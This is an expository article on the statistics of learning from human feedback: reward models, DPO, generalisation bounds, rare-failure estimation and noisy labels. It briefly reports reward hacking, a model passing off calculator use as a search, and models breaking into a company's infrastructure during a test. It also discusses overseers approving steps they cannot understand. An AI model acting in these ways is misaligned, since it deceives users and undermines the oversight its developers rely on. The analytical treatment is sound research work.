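# Empirical risk minimisation on human feedback: what labels and evaluator agreement can guarantee

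## Human feedback as training data

A large language model gets its general abilities by learning to predict the next word across a very large body of text. It can then answer a request in many ways, only some of which people would want. Developers therefore train it further on judgements of its outputs, such as whether an answer is correct or which of two answers is better. The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), though the judge is now often another AI model. The person or AI model that judges is called an evaluator, and each recorded judgement is a label. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt.

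A finite set of labels can cover only a small part of the practically endless requests a model will meet in use. Developers deal with this by using an old statistical procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM). They choose the model with the lowest average error on the labels they have, from all the models they could fit, and expect it to do about as well on everything else. That expectation is mathematically justified under some conditions.

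### One label from start to finish

In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert uses the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." Response A attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Response B attributes it to light interacting with the atmosphere "and stuff". An evaluator picks A, which adds a row to the dataset containing the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

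Some of the evaluator's judgement is lost before it becomes a row of training data. Some interfaces ask evaluators how strongly they prefer one response, for instance on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, but developers usually reduce the answer to chosen and rejected before training. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen response is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and all of them may be wrong. Developers accept the loss because comparing responses is easier than writing them. Most people, for example, can tell a good explanation of the sky from a bad one well before they can write a good one themselves.

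To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as evaluators and collected rankings on some 33,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). For each prompt, an evaluator ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons, and the full dataset contained roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million. Comparisons from the same ranking are not independent, because they share a prompt, an evaluator and that evaluator's mood. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were unrelated, the fitted model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Keeping all the comparisons from one prompt together as a single training example prevented this.

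The evaluators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues considered this high for such a varied task, but two people given the same pair still disagreed more than a quarter of the time.

### Risk and empirical risk

*Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (Vapnik, 1991) describes learning from labels with three components. A generator draws cases $x$ independently from a fixed but unknown distribution. A supervisor gives each case a label $y$ by a rule that is also fixed and unknown and may involve chance. A learning machine can implement any function $f$ in a given set $F$. With preference data, $x$ is a prompt together with two responses, the supervisor is the evaluator, and $y$ is the evaluator's choice. The set $F$ contains every scoring rule that a given neural network can compute as its weights vary.

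A loss $L(y, f(x))$ measures how badly the prediction $f(x)$ fits the label $y$. The risk of $f$ is its expected loss on a new case from the same source:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(y, f(x))\big]$$

Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows the distribution. What developers can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss over the $n$ labels they hold:

$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i))$$

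ERM selects the function $\hat f$ in $F$ that minimises $\hat R$. The aim is for $R(\hat f)$ to be close to the smallest risk of any function in $F$.

A rule can have zero empirical risk and still predict new cases no better than chance. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives the example of a newcomer to an island who tastes some papayas and wants to predict from colour and softness which others will be tasty. Suppose that half of all papayas are tasty. One possible rule repeats the recorded verdict for any papaya that exactly matches one in the sample and predicts "not tasty" for the rest. Its empirical risk is zero, so ERM may well select it, but it is wrong for half of all new papayas. The usual remedy is to restrict $F$ before looking at the data so that it excludes pure memorising, though a narrow $F$ may contain no good rule.

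### From choices to scores

To apply ERM to comparisons, developers need a loss that connects a score for each response with a choice between two. Nearly all of them take it from a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of an evaluator preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

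$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss for one label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the evaluator made:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

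Suppose a model scores the Rayleigh answer one point above the vague one. It then predicts that evaluators will prefer A with probability $\sigma(1) = 0.73$. If the label agrees, the loss is $-\log 0.73 = 0.31$; if the evaluator picked B, it is $-\log 0.27 = 1.31$. Larger gaps lower the loss on agreeing labels only a little and raise it a lot on the others:

| Score of A minus score of B | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the label is A | Loss if the label is B |
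|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

If many evaluators judge the pair and 73% of them choose A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 1, where it is 0.58. A gap of 4 raises it to 1.09, which is worse than the 0.69 of a model that scores both equally. Minimising this loss therefore leads to scores that match the frequency of the choices, and where people disagree, even the best possible model has a loss well above zero.

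Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so comparisons within prompts cannot show whether a good poem deserves a higher score than a good proof. A more substantive restriction is that score differences add. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the model implies that 88% prefer A to C. No set of scores can represent circular preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* that real preferences can be circular when the choices are complex, and that they also drift over time and with the framing of the question. The model is a convenient approximation that worked in early RLHF and is still used.

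### Two ways from labels to a policy

The older method uses a reward model, usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Developers fit it to the comparisons with the loss above. Fitting by maximum likelihood is a case of ERM, so everything about risk and empirical risk applies. Ouyang and colleagues split their evaluators into five groups and trained reward models on the choices of four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of evaluators in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of evaluators in the group left out 69.6% of the time. That is about as well as one evaluator's choice predicts another's.

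Next comes reinforcement learning. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's probabilities towards responses with high scores. InstructGPT's policy practised on about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels, so every reward came from the reward model. Developers commonly maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

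where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from. The second term is the KL penalty (after the statisticians Kullback and Leibler). It grows as the policy favours responses that the starting model rarely gave. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences (2019)*, an early application of reward models to language, already included it to keep the policy from moving too far. The reason is that a reward model is reliable only near the responses it learned from, and a policy that wanders off may find high scores that reflect the reward model's mistakes (reward hacking). The penalty also preserves some variety in the responses.

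How strong is the pull? For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the two answers about the sky have a score gap of 1 and the starting model gives them equally often. At $\beta = 1$ the best policy gives A 2.7 times as often as the other answer, or 73% of the time, which matches the share of evaluators who preferred A. At $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1. A weak penalty therefore turns a moderate majority among evaluators into a policy that almost always gives the majority's answer. Some developers now omit the penalty, as in the reinforcement learning runs described in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026).

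The second way skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read the formula for the best policy backwards. If each reward has a best policy, then each policy is the best one for some reward, namely $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses in a comparison, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

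$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}}\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}}\mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is thus also ERM on comparisons, with the policy as the function to fit. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and each label has a loss of 0.69. Training then raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, most strongly on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. The policy generates no new text during training, so the method is simpler and needs less compute, but no evaluator or reward model scores what the changed policy would write. DPO remains in use alongside reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026), for example, describes two stages of DPO. The second prepares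 a research agent for later reinforcement learning, using pairs that favour, among other things, calling a search tool before answering.

### Who judges in 2026

Human comparisons were the main source of labels for InstructGPT. By 2026 they are one of several sources, and developers choose among them largely according to the task. When a program can check the result, developers usually use one to compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or to run tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making a task checkable by program whenever possible. It reasons that a program is fast, nearly free and gives the same score every time, while a learned reward model is an approximation with errors that a policy can exploit.

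No such program exists for open-ended work such as advice or long reports. A common approach is to use a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria. An AI judge assesses a response on each criterion, and the training system combines the results into one reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the judge. People often still write the criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the approach, covers work that trained models on rubrics from experts, and other work in which a mix of program checks and rubrics did better than either alone.

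Direct human preference remains the natural source of training data on taste, tone and clarity, and companies collect it from paid evaluators and from users of their products. The proportions of leading models' training data that come from people and from AI judges are not public.

### What a guarantee consists of

A mathematical guarantee for ERM typically has this form:

$$\Pr\Big[\, R(\hat f) \le \min_{f \in F} R(f) + \varepsilon \,\Big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

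With probability at least $1-\delta$, the fitted function's risk exceeds the lowest risk available in $F$ by at most $\varepsilon$. Suppose risk is the share of wrong predictions, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$. A developer could then be 95% confident that the reward model mispredicts new choices at most three percentage points more often than the best model in $F$. The number of labels this requires depends on how rich $F$ is.

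Such a statement has four parts, and it is easy to quote only the number. The quantity here is the risk of a reward model. A developer may care more about the policy's regret, which is how much worse it does, by the true goal, than the best available policy, and a bound on the reward model's risk is not a bound on that regret. The probability is needed because the sample is random and may, for example, contain only prompts where the longer answer was better. The source of cases is the distribution from which both the labelled cases and the new cases are drawn, and the bound holds only for that distribution. In Vapnik's setting, the assumptions are that cases arrive independently and that neither their source nor the supervisor's rule changes.

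Vapnik's risk measures how far a model's outputs are from the supervisor's responses, which may not be correct. If evaluators reliably prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, a reward model with the lowest possible risk will also score the confident wrong answers higher.

We therefore need four assumptions to conclude from a low average loss that a policy will serve people well. One is that new cases resemble the training cases. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from users of an OpenAI test page and were over 96% English, so a good fit to them is weak evidence about, say, legal questions in Hindi. Another is that the labels are right, or at least that their errors follow no pattern.

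The policy's outputs also need to stay similar to those that people labelled. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between outputs of models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, which is meant to change the outputs. Lambert and Calandra, in *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023), observed that developers tend to take a rising reward as a sign of a better model, although nobody had shown that the two are correlated.

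The last assumption is that extra evaluators add information. InstructGPT's contractors had passed the same screening test, worked from the same detailed instructions and asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room. This probably made them more consistent, but it also gave them common reasons to make the same mistake.

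## What a sample of labels guarantees about new cases of the same kind

Suppose a developer buys 1,000 new labels to test a trained reward model. The test cases come independently from the same source as the cases the model will be used on later, and the model mispredicts 28% of the labels. Its true error rate over everything that source could produce is probably not exactly 28%, so the developer needs to know how far off that estimate might be.

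The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an answer in 1963 that requires no knowledge of the source. Take $n$ independent quantities that each lie between 0 and 1. The chance that their average misses its expected value by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Here each quantity is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the average is the measured error $\hat R$ and the expected value is the risk $R$. If we set that chance to $\delta$ and solve for $\varepsilon$, we get, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

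$$|R - \hat R| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For 1,000 labels and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.043, so if the observed error rate is 28%, the true rate lies between about 24% and 32%. The margin does not depend on the size of the network or the difficulty of the task. Halving it takes four times as many labels.

### Choosing among many models

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model that the developer fixed before seeing the labels. ERM instead picks a model because it did well on these labels, and some of that success may be luck. If ERM uses 20 labels to choose among a million models that all guess at random, each model has a chance of about one in a million of matching all 20, so there is a 61% chance that at least one does. When that happens, ERM selects a model with an empirical risk of zero and a true error rate of 50%.

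The usual repair is the union bound: the chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. With $M$ candidate models, the chance that any of them has a misleading score is at most $2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, which gives

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a million candidates, a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence, that is about 3,500 labels. A single fixed model would need 738. Each further tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds only about 460 labels. Every candidate's measured error is then within 0.05 of the truth, and the one with the lowest measured error is at most 0.10 worse than the best candidate. (It may look 0.05 better than it is, while the best one looks 0.05 worse.)

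The formula requires far more labels for a neural network, because the number of candidates is so large. A reward model with a billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings. The logarithm of that number is about 11 billion, so the formula requires 2.2 trillion labels. InstructGPT's dataset had at most 1.2 million comparisons. Even if they had all been independent, the margin would be 68, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

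Theorists have finer ways to measure a set of models than counting its members. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use the size of a cover, which is the smallest collection of models such that every model in the set has a near neighbour in the collection. If the set contains every conceivable pattern of preferences, their upper limit on the size of the cover is

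$$\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\right)^{|H|\,|X|\,|Y|^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted distance between neighbours, and $|H|$, $|X|$ and $|Y|$ are the numbers of users, prompts and responses. The exponent is the number of different questions one could put to an evaluator. A bound that uses this limit asks for more labels than there are questions, at which point there is nothing left to predict. Tighter bounds are possible for narrower sets of models.

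A model can generalise well even when the bound is useless. InstructGPT's reward models, for example, did almost as well on new evaluators as on those who had labelled their training data. The union bound covers every setting of the weights, including those that memorise the labels, but training reaches only a tiny fraction of all settings.

A held-out test set avoids the problem. The developer fixes the model before drawing fresh labels, so there is only one candidate and the margin of 0.043 holds for a network of any size. The margin stops holding once test results influence which model the developer keeps. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) shows that choosing among $M$ saved versions of a policy adds a term that depends on $\log M$ to the error bound, as in the union bound. If a developer compares 20 versions on the same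 1,000 labels, the margin grows from 0.043 to 0.058.

That figure assumes that all 20 versions existed before the test. Developers more often look at a score, change something and test again. If they learn only whether each new version did better or worse than the last, there are $2^{100}$ possible sequences of results after 100 rounds, each of which could have led to a different final model. The union bound has to cover all of them, which widens the margin to 0.19.

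### Bounds made for human feedback

A thousand preference labels may contain much less information than a thousand independent draws, because the labels share evaluators and prompts. Several recent bounds account for this.

Barreto and colleagues assume that a developer draws $m$ evaluators at random from the population the model will serve and collects $n$ labels from each. For one fixed model, with the loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

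$$|R - \hat R| \le \frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\,\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies from case to case for the same evaluator, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from one evaluator to another. More labels per evaluator reduce only the effect of $V_{\text{within}}$, so with a fixed group of evaluators, extra labelling cannot reduce the margin below the part due to $V_{\text{between}}$.

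Suppose there are 40,000 labels, with a within-evaluator variance of 0.19 and a between-evaluator variance of 0.01. The margin is 0.084 if 40 people give 1,000 labels each, and 0.006 if 40,000 people give one each. For a given number of labels, the bound is always tightest when each evaluator gives only one. That is often impractical, as the paper acknowledges, but the bound suggests that a company with a few dozen contractors should spend any further money on new evaluators. These evaluators would also need to resemble the users, which a screened group like InstructGPT's contractors may not.

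The same paper uses the bound to analyse when a reward model should distinguish between users. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a model that ignores who is asking must be wrong about many of them. A model that can tell users apart has a lower best possible loss, but it belongs to a larger set of models and so may need more labels. If everyone agrees, the extra labels bring no benefit. Barreto and colleagues propose a compromise that learns a common set of reward features from all evaluators' labels, then uses a few labels from a new user to set the weight of each feature. In their experiments with language models, the benefit grew with the number of evaluators and with how much their preferences differed.

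For the policy itself, Tang and colleagues compare the measured score on $n$ prompts, with $K$ responses to each, with the true expected score. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The score includes the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, and the log-ratio $\ell$ of the policy's probability to the starting model's is clipped to lie between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, which keeps rare extreme responses from dominating the average. For a fixed policy, the gap is at most

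$$(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{2nK}}\right) + C\sqrt{L} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[|\ell-\ell^{\tau}|\big]$$

The part in large brackets comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality once to prompts and once to responses. $L$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of data it was trained on. $C$ is a coverage coefficient that equals 1 if the policy's prompts and responses match that data and grows as they diverge from it. The final term is the distortion from clipping, where $\ell^{\tau}$ is the clipped ratio.

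With 1,000 prompts, four responses to each, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\tau = 5$, the sampling part is 0.14. With 100,000 prompts it falls to 0.014. If the reward model's typical error is 0.1 and the coverage coefficient is 3, the middle term is 0.3 whatever the number of prompts. Preference labels can reduce this term, but the bound includes only the remaining error $L$, not the number of labels. Developers usually cannot measure $L$, because it compares the reward model with the true reward and they only have choices between pairs.

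The bound also favours more prompts over more responses per prompt. If every response takes the same effort, the best plan is one response per prompt, for much the same reason that one label per evaluator is best in the bound by Barreto and colleagues. A new prompt also brings a new response, so it adds more than a second response to an old prompt. When reading a prompt takes eight times as much effort as writing a response, the best number rises to four responses per prompt.

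Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) use algorithmic stability instead in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. If replacing one training prompt barely changes the policy's score on any prompt, the policy cannot have memorised much about individual prompts, so its training score must be close to its true score. They prove that the policy's regret, measured on the reward minus the KL penalty, shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is again the number of prompts. The rate does not depend on how many features describe a response.

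The analysis makes strong assumptions. The true reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the training algorithm can observe that reward directly, and the features seen in training come to cover almost all the features that matter. The analysis does not include evaluators or their errors. Stochastic gradient ascent, the version closest to practice, also needs about $n^4$ training steps to reach the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, or $10^{16}$ steps for 10,000 prompts. Li and colleagues checked the rates in simulations with 24 and 32 dimensions, which are far simpler than a language model.

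So a developer cannot use any of these results to work out how many labels will make a policy good enough. The two results that cover the policy do not account for the number of labels. Barreto and colleagues do, but their result covers only the reward model.

### Failures too rare to sample

A margin of 0.043 is too wide for a failure that should happen less than once in a million uses. A run of trials without any failures gives a sharper bound. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$. This falls to 5% when $np = \ln 20$, which is almost exactly 3. After $n$ trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

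After 3,000 trials with no observed failures, the failure rate could still be 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million takes three million such trials. These figures assume that the grader notices every failure; if it notices only half, the limit doubles. Such small rates matter because many models already look nearly perfect. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) points out that a model with 99.9% accuracy fails 100 times as often as one with 99.999% accuracy.

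Large companies face the same limit. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model and counting failures. The project covered about 1.3 million conversations, but the company does not expect it to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a sample of one million.

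Even for more common failures, the replayed cases have to be of the same kind as the real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of 21. That forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. The forecast rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and the real environment, and very little came from changes in what users asked. Across all 20 behaviours, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, though they did better where rates changed substantially.

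A small sample can support conclusions about rarer events only with extra information or an extra assumption. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, assume that the tail of the distribution has a regular shape. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour, even if it is tiny. They take the ten highest probabilities, put them on a scale where theory predicts a straight line against the logarithm of the number of queries, and extend the line. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten. That margin is wide, but without the forecast a developer would have only a test that found no failures. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test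 queries, and an attacker who adapts to the model would violate this assumption.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use access to a model's weights to estimate small probabilities of harmful answers with few samples. Given 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of them when it gave its single most likely answer. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Their method uses importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations so that harmful answers become common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. The average over all samples is a correct estimate for the original model. With 500 samples they could estimate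 probabilities near one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples with no harmful answers would only rule out rates above 0.6%.

These estimates apply to one exact wording. For Phi-4, one request for ways to spread xenophobic attitudes had about a one-in-a-million probability of a harmful response, and a harmless-looking paraphrase raised it to 19%. The altered model must also fail in the same ways as the original, or a small sample will miss part of the risk. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PosteriorBench*, using a billion labelled responses from a small model as the reference. No method they tried reproduced rare behaviour faithfully with little compute. Prompting took little compute but gave an unrepresentative selection, and fine-tuning on real examples overtook it only after about a million model runs, many of which were used to find the examples.

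Outsiders usually have no access to a model's weights. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only prompts and responses. It keeps the prompts that produced the most extreme responses, searches near them for prompts that produce more extreme ones, and repeats. If each step keeps the most extreme tenth, three steps reach events with a probability of one in a thousand. As few as 200 evaluations were enough to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long outputs. However, the prompts are strings of tokens generated by a mathematical formula, so the probabilities are useful for comparing models but do not estimate how often users will see such outputs.

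### Constant retraining and low stakes

The guarantees so far require new cases to come from the same source as the labelled sample. In 2021 Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, described a setting in which this requirement no longer matters. He calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions has little effect, so that we only care about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When users start asking about something new, the system may answer badly until its developers label the new cases and train on them, but the damage in the meantime is small.

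Christiano's formal goal is for the system's total utility over $T$ decisions to fall short of an aligned model's by at most an amount of order

$$\rho\, k \sqrt{T}$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, assuming the system behaves well afterwards. The delay $k$ is the number of decisions between collecting data and using a model trained on it. Since the total grows only with the square root of $T$, the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. For example, if $\rho = 1$ and $k = 100$, the bound, ignoring constant factors, is 100,000 after a million decisions, or 0.1 per decision. After 100 million decisions, it is 0.01 per decision.

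The argument first splits the total regret into losses from single decisions, each compared with what an aligned model would have done from the same point. If the training signal is right on average about those losses, the system can learn from each decision by gradient descent. For convex (bowl-shaped) losses, a standard theorem in online learning keeps the total regret over $T$ decisions to order $\sqrt T$ for any sequence of inputs, whatever their source. This bound is relative to the best model the system could have learned, so it is useful only if at least one such model does well on the cases that arise. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and for them Christiano gives a plausibility argument, not a proof, that any failure of gradient descent to find the best model should hold back aligned and unaligned systems alike.

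*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) describes results in which a KL penalty reduces the growth of regret from $\sqrt T$ to $\log T$. For a million decisions, $\sqrt T$ is 1,000 and the natural logarithm is about 14. With suitable coverage, the number of samples needed to bring regret down to $\varepsilon$ also grows as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Regret in these results refers to the penalised objective, so a policy with low regret can still be far from the best unpenalised one.

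Christiano's argument fails when a single mistake can be irreversible. If one decision can destroy everything of value, then $\rho$ is as large as everything of value, and the bound allows that loss at the first step, before new labels can help. Even when the stakes are modest, a system with good average performance can make many mistakes in a row. If its regret is 1,000 units below its limit, it could make 1,000 consecutive one-unit mistakes without exceeding that limit. Some current systems clearly do not fit the assumption of low stakes. Xun and colleagues cite OpenAI models that broke into the production infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. For decisions like these, developers still have to estimate rare failures in advance.

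Christiano accepts this and proposes dividing alignment into a low-stakes part and the handling of catastrophes. He would work on the low-stakes part first because it is easier to state precisely. Once unfamiliar inputs are set aside, the main remaining question is whether the training objective rewards the right behaviour on the cases that arise. This seems a fair defence of the bound as a research tool, but it offers no reassurance about a system that can do irreversible harm.

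Even the low-stakes part of the problem is hard. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still do great damage there if people could not understand what the steps were doing, because evaluators would approve each step and retraining on their labels would make the next one more likely.

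## What training learns from noisy labels and from evaluators who disagree

More labels bring a reward model closer to the source of those labels. Since Bradley–Terry fitting matches scores to the frequency of the choices, unlimited labels of which a share $q$ favours A lead to a score gap of

$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

This formula depends only on $q$. If $q$ is 62%, the gap is 0.49, whether 62% of evaluators firmly prefer A, every evaluator leans slightly towards A, or 70% prefer A and some people clicked the wrong button. Extra labels make the estimate of $q$ more precise, but they do not show which of these cases produced it.

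### Random label error

Suppose 70% of evaluators prefer A, and random slips reverse one label in five. A label then favours A in two cases: the evaluator prefers A and makes no slip (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56), or prefers B and slips (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06). Together that is 62%, so the learned gap falls from 0.85 to 0.49, but A stays ahead. For a true share $p$ and a flip rate $\varepsilon$,

$$q - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

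The majority therefore keeps its side as long as the flip rate is below one half.

Flipped labels shrink large gaps the most. If 99% prefer A, the same flip rate cuts the gap from 4.60 to 1.35, and no preference, however strong, can produce a gap above 1.39. A reward model trained on these labels understates how much worse a terrible answer is than a mediocre one.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this by swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels in a public preference dataset. Swapping 10% lowered the reward models' accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap halved at a flip rate of 16% in a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% in one with 2 billion. The formula predicts 25% for small gaps and less for large ones. A developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss this much noise. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the closest scores did far more harm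 than reversing a random 30%. The flip rate on those pairs was 100%, so the errors were no longer random.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

A developer who knows the flip rate can solve the equation above for $p$: (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.7. Most pairs have only one label, however, so the correction has to go into the loss. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use

$$\tilde L = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(\text{label}) - \varepsilon\, L(\text{reversed label})}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

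which adapts a correction for classification that *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) credits to a 2013 paper by Natarajan and others. At a score gap of 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the ordinary losses of 0.31 for label A and 1.31 for label B become −0.02 and 1.65. If the correct label is A, the recorded label is A 80% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65 = 0.31, exactly as with clean labels.

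The correction makes the average loss more variable. At a flip rate of 40%, the weights on the two losses are 3 and −2. At 49% they are 25.5 and −24.5, so the result is a small difference between large numbers. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the number of labels needed for a given regret grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ if the policy is a simple function of fixed features and the starting model's responses cover those features. Compared with noise-free labels, that is 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20%, 25 times as many at 40% and 2,500 times as many at 49%. At 50%, every pair splits evenly and the labels contain no information.

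In one of their experiments, they trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews using 10,000 comparisons, 40% of which they had flipped. Ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, and the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as with clean labels. Label smoothing, a common alternative that adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it, reached 0.83. Smoothing shrinks the gaps a second time, which would reduce 0.49 to 0.29 in the example above. It did help when they trained a separate reward model first.

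Chowdhury and colleagues knew the flip rate because they had added the flips themselves. In ordinary data the rate is unknown, and it cannot be worked out from single labels, since 70% support with 20% of labels flipped gives the same observed split as 62% support with none flipped. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes a method that estimates the chance that each label is wrong. With 20% of labels flipped, a flipped label received a higher estimate than an intact one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In unaltered data, the method also tended to flag labels that conflicted with an independent reward model. Some of those labels are probably errors, but others may come from people with unusual tastes, and changing them would remove a minority's votes.

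### When ordinary training tolerates noise

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied how much noise training can withstand without any correction. Their model represents each prompt as a point on a high-dimensional sphere. The points form two clusters, and the right answer for one cluster is the wrong answer for the other. Risk is the share of new prompts on which the trained policy favours the wrong answer. With $N$ prompts in $d$ dimensions, and $\gamma$ measuring how tight the clusters are, they prove that

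$$R \le c\,\exp\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right) \quad\text{if}\quad \varepsilon \le \frac12 - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N}}$$

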